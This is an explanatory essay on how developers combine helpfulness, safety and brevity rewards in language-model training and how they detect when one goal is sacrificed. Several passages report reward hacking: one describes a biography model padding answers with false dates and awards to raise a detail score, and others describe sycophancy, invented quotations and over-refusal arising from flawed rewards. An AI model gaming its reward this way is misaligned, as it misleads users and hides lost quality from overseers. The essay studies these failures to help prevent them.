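Even if every weight worked as intended, a common objection is that some points on the Pareto front are out of reach for a weighted sum. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this limitation well known. Suppose a policy can give three responses to a sensitive question, with these invented scores:

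| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 90 | 40 |
| Partial answer | 60 | 60 |
| Refusal | 40 | 90 |

No response is better than another on both goals. With equal weights, the full answer and the refusal each average 65 and the partial answer averages 60. With any other weights that add up to 1, the partial answer still scores 60 and one of the others scores more than 65. A weighted sum therefore never selects the partial answer.

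But a language model can choose its responses at random. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 65 on both goals, so the partial answer is no longer on the Pareto front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that if the policy can be any random mixture, the achievable averages form a shape with no dents, and every point on its front has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. The paper also shows that this fails for policies that always give the same response.

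The weights can't always select a trade-off that a policy can reach. With equal weights, every mixture of full answers and refusals scores 65, so the reward doesn't favour the even mixture. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.51, the full answer scores 65.5 and the refusal 64.5, so the best policy always gives the full answer. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer an objective that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable scores, which would select the even mixture here.

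A KL penalty makes the jump more gradual. If all three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 1, a policy with a helpfulness weight of 0.51 gives the full answer about 73% of the time and the refusal about 27%. The balance then depends on β as well as the weights.

An even mixture may also be a poor outcome for users. Half would get a refusal and half an answer that scores badly on safety, whereas with the partial answer everyone would get the same response. The proof is about averages, so the mixture counts as an improvement.

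The proof doesn't carry over directly to a trained network, which can't represent every possible policy and may stop improving before it reaches the best one it can represent. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained networks with a version of PPO on tasks that included robot control. The paper lists its use of weighted sums as a limitation because they can't recover dents in the front, and it leaves open when this kind of training approximately covers the front. A developer could fill such a dent by training two models and choosing between them at random for each request, but would then be deliberately giving users the mixture of refusals and unsafe answers.

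## Which ways of combining rewards keep a goal from being traded away?

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can offset a loss on any other. A developer can rule out some of these trades by changing the form of the reward instead of its weights. The table shows the main ways to combine a helpfulness score h and a safety score s.

| Design | Rule | What it protects | How it can fail |
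|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Maximise average h while average harm stays below a limit | The average level of safety | Very safe replies can offset a few harmful ones |
| Switch | Use s if the prompt or the reply looks unsafe, otherwise h | Safety, where the switch detects a risk | One of the two scores is always ignored |
| Product | h · s | Both goals, against complete failure | A small loss of safety can pay for a larger gain in helpfulness |
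| Diminishing returns | log σ(h − h_ref) + log σ(s − s_ref) | The score that is further below its reference value | If both scores are low, it works almost like a plain sum |
| Strict priority | Correct the most important goal that a reply fails | Goals at the top of the order | Goals lower down get little training |

### A limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treat safety as a constraint when training the policy to be more helpful. They started from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model that gave harmful responses to about half of their test prompts.

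The method begins with crowdworkers judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for each quality. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal can rank low for helpfulness and high for harmlessness, and the crowdworker doesn't have to decide which matters more. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

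The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, whose score C is higher for more harmful responses. Its loss combines the usual comparison of two responses with an extra term for each response:

−log σ(z · C), where z is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one

For a harmful response, this term is 0.31 if the cost is 1 and 1.31 if the cost is −1, so training pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. An ordinary reward model has no such dividing line, so a limit on its score would have no clear meaning.

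The policy then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

R is the reward model's score, and d makes the limit stricter or looser. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average cost.

To enforce the limit, the algorithm maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), where λ is a weight that changes during training, known as a Lagrange multiplier. In its simplest form, the update is

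new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (E[C] + d))

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. A higher λ makes harm count for more relative to helpfulness.

In the four-response example, suppose the developer requires 95% of responses to be safe at β = 1. With all weights at 1, only 80% are safe, so the weight on safety rises to about 2.54. A plain weighted sum with that weight would give the same policy. With the constraint, however, the developer doesn't have to find the weight, and it adjusts if the policy or the prompts change.

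Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, with fresh responses and labels each time. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. Crowdworkers' labels showed the share of harmful responses falling from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

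They also trained policies on the fixed sum R − ν · C, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. With ν at 5 or more, the policy gave up helpfulness for harmlessness, and with ν at 0.5 or less it did the opposite. With ν at 1 or 2, GPT-4 judged that the policy improved on both goals, but less than with Safe RLHF.

That last result is slightly surprising, since a constraint only finds a weight for combining the rewards. The best weight may change during training, so that no fixed value stays right, or it may lie between the fixed values that Dai and colleagues tried. Their experiment is good evidence that an adaptive weight is easier to get right, but not that every fixed weight would do worse.

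A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful responses. If 19 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in 20 is harmful. The limit also applies to the cost model's scores rather than to harm itself, and in the second and third rounds the model put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising until helpfulness has little effect on training.

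A constraint on safety does not protect brevity. In the four-response example, average brevity falls from 0.63 to 0.34 under the 95% limit, slightly lower than with all weights at 1. The developer could add a second constraint to hold brevity at its starting value. Average helpfulness then ends at 0.61, just below where it started, so in this example protecting both of the other goals prevents training from improving helpfulness.

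### Caps on scores that no longer help

A constraint can also stop a score from rising too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) look for the point on each reward model's scale where a higher score stops meaning a better response. They then train the policy to reach these points without going past them.

A cap protects the other goals indirectly, by weakening the term that competes with them. If a developer caps average helpfulness at 1 in the four-response example, the effective weight on helpfulness falls from 1 to about 0.74, and brevity ends at 0.48 instead of 0.37. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the incentive for a competing task works the same way.

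The caps are hard to set because finding the right values requires a better measure of quality than the reward model, and a developer who had one for every response would train on it directly. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the right values depend on how the reward models correlate with one another, so a developer can't set each cap separately.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that caps, like a KL penalty, keep the policy unnecessarily close to its starting point. They argue that reward models mostly fail on unfamiliar responses, whatever the score. In their experiments, a reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model on 76% of comparisons when the responses resembled its training data, but on only 58% when they didn't. A cap treats both kinds of response alike, whereas their method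 discourages the policy from choosing words that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data.

### Switching between two scores

For its Llama 2 chat models of 2023, Meta did not add the safety and helpfulness scores together. Both scores ran from 0 to 1, and for each response the reward came from one of them:

R = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score is below 0.15

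R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose two answers to an untagged question both score 0.90 for helpfulness. If one has a safety score of 0.10 and the other 0.20, their rewards are 0.10 and 0.90. A response below the safety threshold can't receive a reward above 0.15, however helpful it is.

On untagged prompts, the safety score has no effect once it is above the threshold, so 0.20 counts the same as 0.99. On tagged prompts, helpfulness has no effect, so a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.99 beats a useful answer with one of 0.95, which can encourage over-refusal. The rule can also favour an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, because a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns less than an unsafe one with a safety score of 0.10.

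The switch also depends on how accurately the safety model identifies unsafe responses. On Meta's test set, about 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. If the same rates held for untagged prompts, the rule would score nearly half of the unsafe responses on helpfulness alone.

A stricter switch is a gate, which gives an unsafe response no reward at all. In the four-response example, only response C is unsafe, so the gate lowers its total from 2 to 0 and leaves the other totals unchanged. These are the averages at β = 1, with all weights at 1:

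| | Helpfulness | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Weighted sum with safety gate | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

The gate works very well for safety and reduces helpfulness only a little. But a gate protects only the goal it is applied to, and brevity falls slightly further than before because most of the probability removed from C goes to B, the longest response.

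The gate also works only if every safe response has a total above zero, because it gives unsafe responses a reward of zero. That is true here, but if the curt refusal D had a total of −1, the gate would rank the unsafe response above D.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a smoother version of a gate to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

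r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline case. A response that severely violates the policy therefore gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

The approach replaces refusal training, which teaches a model to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this can be brittle, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspiciously worded one. GPT-5 withheld the specific figures even when the request was worded neutrally, but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist.

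If a refusal scored 0 for helpfulness, multiplying its helpfulness and safety scores would give a reward of 0, the same as for a severe violation, so training would not favor the refusal over the violation. The helpfulness score therefore also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI also fine-tunes the model on examples of direct answers, partial answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that redirect the user.

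Multiplying the rewards still allows some trades. A cautious answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 and perfect safety gets a reward of 0.50. A more detailed one with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.56, so training favours it despite the borderline violation. After a 30% drop from perfect safety, the combined reward is still higher if helpfulness rises by more than 43%. The loss becomes impossible to offset with helpfulness only as safety approaches zero.

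OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in a controlled experiment. The two models had the same architecture, similar to o4-mini, and differed only in the kind of safety training they received, not the amount. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, an automated grader found that safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale.

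The size of that last gain partly reflects the scale. It gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, which is close to what the new reward encourages. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy provide a more independent check. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Responses judged safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
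| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models: o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models: GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In the remaining pairs, reviewers found the two responses equally helpful. In the controlled experiment, responses they rated clearly unsafe were a third less common with safe-completions than with refusal training. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence about the reward because those models differ in many other ways.

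Failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled models shifted in the same direction.

These results support OpenAI's approach as a whole, but they don't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed. The controlled experiment changed the fine-tuning examples as well as the reward, and OpenAI did not report a version that added the same scores. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared adding with multiplying, using the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and different helpfulness and safety reward models from OpenAI's. On three sets of prompts, the policies trained on the sum and on the product differed by at most 0.01 points on either goal. The indirect-helpfulness score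 may therefore explain more of OpenAI's gains than the multiplication does.

### Making extra reward worth less

Another way to limit trades is to shrink the value of each further point once a score is already good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Before adding the reward terms, they transform each one:

u_i = log σ(r_i − r_ref,i)

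Here r_ref,i is a reference value that represents an acceptable response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r_i − r_ref,i) is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference on goal i. The sum of the logarithms is the log of the product of these probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every goal.

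Suppose both references are 0, and compare these two answers:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | −3 | 2 | −3.06 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.79 |

The plain sum favours Answer 1, whose very high helpfulness makes up for poor safety. The transformed sum clearly favours Answer 2. Even if Answer 1's helpfulness rose without limit, its transformed sum would increase by less than 0.01.

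This is because a small increase in r_i raises u_i by 1 − σ(r_i − r_ref,i) times that increase. For Answer 1, this factor is 0.007 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, so a small improvement in safety counts about 142 times as much as an equal improvement in helpfulness.

The protection disappears when the competing goal also scores badly. If helpfulness is at −4 and safety at −1, the factors are 0.98 and 0.73. A rise in helpfulness then adds more to the combined reward than an equal fall in safety removes, so training can make an unsafe answer less safe. The transform gives more weight to whichever goal is further below its reference, which depends on the references the developer chooses.

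The transform also does little when scores lie close together, because the curve is then almost a straight line. In the four-response example, brevity still falls at the start of training if each term's reference is its starting average. A developer could raise the reference for brevity or multiply all the scores by a constant before the transform, but either change would mean tuning numbers by hand again.

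### A strict order of priority

Sometimes no gain on one goal should make up for a loss on another. For example, a short proof is useless if it is wrong. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) build this kind of priority into training. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

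Jang and colleagues adapt multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with a specialist model for each goal or group of goals. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response. One specialist then acts as the teacher, and the student learns to match its probabilities for each next token. The teacher is usually chosen based on the subject of the prompt, but Jang and colleagues choose it based on what is wrong with the response.

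In the main experiment, the order is correctness, then reasoning quality, then concision. One teacher covers the first two goals and another covers concision. For each response, the method works through the list:

1. If the answer is wrong, the accuracy teacher corrects it.
2. If the answer is right but the reasoning falls short, the accuracy teacher corrects it too.
3. If both are good enough but the response is longer than others to the same prompt, the concision teacher corrects it.
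4. If the response passes every check, the student's own earlier probabilities serve as the target, so it hardly changes.

The method therefore never rewards a wrong answer for being shorter. It also avoids the problem that made reasoning collapse in Lee and colleagues' GRPO runs, where the shortest of several wrong answers got a positive advantage.

A concision teacher might still give high probability to words that the accuracy teacher makes unlikely. To prevent this, at each token the method removes the part of the lower-priority teacher's correction that points against the higher-priority teacher's. This is the same kind of projection that ORPG applies to gradients, but it works on token probabilities. It is an approximation, and Jang and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees the priority order.

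The student was a model from the AI company Cohere with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Jang and colleagues tested it on three mathematics competitions and measured how much of the specialists' improvement it kept:

retained gain = (student − starting model) / (best specialist − starting model)

A value of 100% means the student matches the best specialist on that goal, and a negative value means it performs worse than the starting model.

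| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% |
| Same teachers, chosen at random | 30.4% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Single reward with a correctness gate | 70.0% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| GDPO, equal weights | −457.9% | −154.4% | 355.8% |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 times | −31.5% | −2.4% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy teacher alone | 100% | 100% | 39.2% |

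With equal weights, GDPO cut the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. This was a hard test for GDPO because its concision reward also counted for wrong answers, without the conditioning that Liu and colleagues recommend. The gated reward had such a condition and kept most of the accuracy gain.

The percentages exaggerate some of the differences. The accuracy specialist scored only 3.3 points higher than the starting model, so strict priority's 33-point lead over the gated reward is 1.1 points of accuracy. The results also varied across three random seeds, with strict priority keeping 89% to 120% of the accuracy gain and 47% to 53% of the concision gain.

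Most of that concision gain did not come from the concision teacher. The accuracy teacher alone had 39.2% of it. Jang and colleagues also report that the check against a higher-priority teacher applied to only 0.6% of responses in this run. Their rule applies this check to every response that goes to the concision teacher, so that teacher can have corrected only about 0.6% of responses. The top goals survived, but the experiment hardly tested whether they would survive serious training for brevity.

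Jang and colleagues call this problem starvation, and a longer list makes it worse. They repeated the experiment with four teachers and five goals:

| Goal, in order of priority | Retained gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90.6% |
| Correct reasoning | 88.6% |
| Checking the result | −6.8% |
| Efficient reasoning | −2.4% |
| Concision | 28.0% |

The two highest goals kept most of their gains, while the next two ended slightly below the starting model. Removing opposing corrections mattered more here. Without that step, the student kept only 54.0% of the accuracy gain, though this comparison used just one training run of each version.

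This result might satisfy someone who cares about correctness above everything else, but few developers rank safety and helpfulness so absolutely. If safety always came first, making a harmless recipe slightly safer would matter more than making it work. A sensible order would therefore need a point at which a response counts as safe enough, and choosing that point raises the same difficulties as choosing Llama 2's threshold. Jang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show how the method would handle a safety goal.

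### Leaving the choice until after training

A developer can also avoid committing to a single trade-off by training several models and comparing the results. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the compute this requires with Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). Like DPO, MODPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning.

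For helpfulness with weight w and safety with weight 1 − w, a developer first trains a safety reward model. The policy then learns from helpfulness comparisons with the loss

loss = −log σ((β · Δ − (1 − w) · Δs) / w)

Here Δ measures how much more the log-probability of the preferred response has risen during training than that of the rejected one, and Δs is the preferred response's safety score minus the rejected one's. If w is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

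The loss is lowest when β · Δ equals the weighted sum of the two differences. Suppose raters chose one response for its helpfulness, and it is 1 point more helpful but 2 points less safe than the other. With equal weights, β · Δ should be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the policy learns to favour the safer response. It favours the more helpful response only when w, the weight on helpfulness, is above two-thirds.

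Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained policies at six weightings, from safety only to helpfulness only, and plotted the resulting front. MODPO did at least as well overall as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. It was generally better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can easily become harmless by refusing. Not counting the reward models, each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning.

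MODPO aims for the same optimum as a weighted sum, so it doesn't by itself keep any goal from being traded away. Its advantage is that the developer can see the trade-offs of each weighting before choosing one. A new weighting still requires a new training run.

Mixing separately trained policies lets a developer change the trade-off without more training. In Rewarded Soups, the developer trains one model for each reward from the same starting point, then averages their parameters using weights that set the trade-off. When Jang and colleagues did this with their accuracy and concision models, equal weights kept 61% of the accuracy gain and 67% of the concision gain. Giving accuracy twice the weight of concision changed these to 73% and 44%. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues' tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, a similar average of two DPO models gave a worse Pareto front than MODPO.

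Liang and colleagues mix the policies' predictions instead of their parameters. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns the responses that do badly on any of them. At every token, it combines the scores that the policies give to each possible next token:

combined score = Σ α_k · (score from policy k) − γ · (score from the negative policy)

The developer can change the weights α_k while the model is in use. All the policies share one network and differ in a short learned prefix, so the method doesn't need several complete models. Computation and working memory still grow with the number of policies. A model with three rewards must process every token four times, though it can do so in parallel.

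PRISM scored higher than GRPO and GDPO on helpfulness and safety in all three sets of prompts. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for GRPO with a weighted sum. Its lead in harmlessness was only 0.02 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts.

In theory, if each policy is exactly optimal for its own reward, multiplying their probabilities gives the same policy as training on the weighted sum, so the same goal is traded away. In the four-response example, a mixture of ideal helpfulness, safety and brevity policies, with weights of 1 and no negative policy, also has an average brevity of 0.37. The developer could raise the weight on brevity without retraining, but would lose as much helpfulness as before. Any extra protection has to come from the negative policy, which makes responses that fail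 badly on one goal less likely.

The weights also had a fairly small effect when Liang and colleagues tested them on a tool-calling benchmark with rewards for correctness, format and length. Putting the most weight on correctness gave an accuracy of 31.5%, compared with 31.1% in their main test. They did not report the effect of changing the balance between helpfulness and safety in a finished model.

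## How can a developer tell that a goal is being sacrificed?

The total reward can rise while one of its terms falls, so a developer who watches only the total won't see the loss. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model trained to write biographies with a three-part reward that included detail and correctness. In runs without a monitor, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, yet overall performance looked high. The model had learned to pad the biographies with exact dates, draft positions and award years, which counted as checkable claims but were often false.

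Plotting each reward component separately would have revealed this loss. But these plots cannot reveal losses in qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as the factual accuracy that the Llama model lost under a strong length penalty. To find such losses, a developer needs tests outside the reward, and the results depend on whose responses they test.

### Test responses and trained responses

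Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed collection of responses, such as the pairs in a benchmark. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues call this the audit distribution. The responses a policy writes after training on the reward form the policy-induced distribution, which can be quite different.

They study what happens when a developer edits a reward to remove one bias, such as a preference for length. In the simplest method, the developer runs a linear regression of the scores on features such as length and confidence, then subtracts the part due to length:

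new score = old score − g · length

Here g is the regression coefficient for length on the audit responses. If the old score rises by 0.5 points for every 100 tokens, the developer subtracts 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Rerunning the regression on the same responses then gives a coefficient of exactly zero. The edit always passes this check, regardless of what a policy trained on the new score writes.

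### What an edit to the reward can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results by comparing a policy optimised for the old reward with one optimised for the new reward. They look at the change in true reward (the actual quality of the responses) and at the average of every other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the other features are known.

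| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The Llama result is classed as substitution because confidence rose as accuracy fell. Contaminated success is easy to mistake for plain success, since the responses get better overall. The outcome can also depend on the audit responses, because a correction fitted to human judgements may differ from one fitted to a language model's.

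### Why a better benchmark doesn't solve the problem

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably separate success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response. They prove this by constructing four cases in which the audit is identical but the outcomes differ.

Suppose every response has a numerical length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the reward model's score is the sum of all three. The developer removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus quality. All four cases share the same audit responses, rewards and edit, so each response's audit score is the same in every case.

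Only the reference policy differs. In each case its features follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, but they are correlated in different ways. When a reward favours length, training also raises whatever goes along with length in that model's own responses. Removing length from the reward removes this side effect, so average confidence changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. The same rule applies to quality. At β = 1, the four cases are:

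| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves quality in the first case, where the model's longer responses tend to be worse, but lowers it in the last case, where they tend to be better. The developer can't tell from the audit which of these models they have, because neither model produced the responses used in the audit.

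The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls, so the policy exploits that feature less. It still qualifies because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, up or down. The proof doesn't depend on this. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the outcome would still count as substitution.

### How far the proof reaches

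The proof assumes single-turn conversations, bounded rewards and features, and policies that each exactly maximize the reward minus the KL penalty. It uses normal distributions, cut off at a large value, only to simplify the calculation.

It also relies on the audit responses not coming from the reference policy. If they do, a developer who knows β can estimate what training would produce by weighting each response by exp(R/β), as in the formula for the optimal policy. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely generates.

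Audits can still be useful, even though the theorem shows that misleading ones exist. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each one. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. A benchmark can therefore help screen out poor reward models, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular edit will succeed.

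### What a developer would have to measure

A second theorem shows that the developer can identify the outcome if they know the change in true reward and the change in the average of every other spurious feature, both measured on the two optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by those changes, but the changes are hard to measure.

The condition requires a complete list of spurious features and a trustworthy measure of true reward. It also assumes that the features aren't redundant. It further assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of text. For example, a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. Because the condition uses averages, it misses a change that makes some responses much more confident and others much less.

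Measurements are noisy, so a change counts only if it is larger than its margin of error. If a developer tests ten independent features at the 5% significance level and none has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept more of these false alarms so that they miss fewer real substitutions.

The classification also needs adjusting when a developer is checking for harm to a goal rather than for a bias. Safety is part of the true reward, not a spurious feature, so an edit that made answers much more helpful and slightly less safe could raise the true reward without changing any spurious feature. Under the classification, that edit would count as a success. A developer who wants to protect safety therefore has to measure it separately, for the same reason they have to log the reward terms separately.

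### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. They asked whether each work measured the change in true reward on the optimised policy, and whether it reported changes in other features from a stated list. None provided all the evidence needed to certify success:

- In five works, true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from new tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves.
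- Twelve reported better responses from the optimised policy but did not report the necessary changes in other features.
- The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward on an optimised policy.

No work measured the optimised policy's confidence, although length penalties probably affect it. The survey doesn't show that the twelve methods failed. Many may have succeeded without sacrificing another goal, and their developers could hardly have followed a standard that Lamparth and colleagues had not yet proposed.

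The new tests show how a correction can pass its audit and still fail. In one, Lamparth and colleagues applied a method by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) to five reward models, each used to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. The method fits a curve relating reward to length across all responses and subtracts it from the scores. The table gives averages over the five models, ignoring the sign of each correlation.

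| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, all AlpacaEval prompts pooled | 0.316 | 0.037 |
| Correlation among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| Correlation among responses to the same GSM8K problem | 0.076 | 0.096 |
| Accuracy of the chosen GSM8K answers | 62.1% | 61.2% |

The pooled correlation nearly vanished, but best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the influence of length grew slightly. Average accuracy fell slightly, mostly because of AllenAI's reward model, whose chosen answers went from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. On AlpacaEval, the correction made the chosen responses slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a length direction from the model's internal state, improved the AlpacaEval results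 for four of the five reward models but worsened them for AllenAI's. The tests did not measure other spurious features, so they can't distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

### A procedure for finding the loss

Suppose a developer wants to add a length penalty to a reward for helpfulness and safety. The following steps would show whether the penalty reduces helpfulness or safety.

1. **Train a comparison run without the new term.** Everything else should stay the same, and both versions need several random seeds, as in the Llama experiment.

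2. **Log every reward term separately.** Separate curves for different kinds of prompt are also useful, as Bai and colleagues found with their over-cautious assistants.

3. **Compare the runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model.** A new term usually changes the spread of the total reward, and at the same β a wider spread moves the policy further. In the four-response example, doubling all three weights lowers average brevity from 0.37 to 0.17, although the balance between the goals is unchanged. The KL divergence rises from 0.22 to 0.66, which reveals that the second policy has simply moved further. The developer can plot each goal against KL divergence and compare the curves at the same distance.

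4. **Test responses from the optimised policy.** Tanwar and Atanasova's behavioural retention, for example, uses fixed test items and can't replace this step. If full training is too expensive, a short run or best-of-n sampling gives an early warning. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the same reward can succeed with one and fail with another.

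5. **Measure qualities that the reward leaves out.** Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, alongside correctness. For a length penalty, the developer could add over-refusal and the share of answers that keep a necessary warning. Accuracy tests should include written answers, because multiple-choice scores barely changed in the Llama experiment.

6. **If quality falls, try weaker versions of the change.** If some intermediate strength gives better responses than no change at all, the original correction was too strong. If every strength makes responses worse, the correction is probably removing something useful, and adjusting its size won't help.

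The lower-compute test in step 4 always chooses the highest-scoring response, which corresponds to having almost no KL penalty. The developer can get closer to real training by choosing a response at random with probability proportional to exp(R/β), which approaches the ideal policy as the number of samples grows. But both methods select only from responses that the starting model already writes, so they may miss a habit that emerges during a long training run.

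Equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal harm either. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little effect on the KL penalty. A small divergence is therefore no reason to skip the tests in step 5.

Those tests also need to be independent of the reward. A judge that follows the same instructions as the reward model will tend to give high scores to responses that exploit flaws in the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward.

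### Qualities that nobody thought to track

A developer can track only the qualities they measure, so they may miss other changes in a policy. Wang and colleagues compare monitoring individual features to a game of "whack-a-mole" and call it unsustainable. Lamparth and colleagues accept the limitation, saying that a developer whose policy passes every test can claim "no substitution within the measured panel" but can't rule out substitution elsewhere.

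An incomplete list of tracked features does less damage if the measure of true reward is good. Suppose a length penalty makes a model invent quotations, and nobody is tracking quotations. If human experts find that the answers have become worse, the developer will know something is wrong, although they may mistake the substitution for overcorrection. But if the answers improve overall despite the invented quotations, the developer will see only the improvement.

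Automated searches can find biases that developers might not think to check for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in the Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in the Llama experiment. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The search examined only the reward model, so a developer would still have to test whether a trained policy learns to produce these features.

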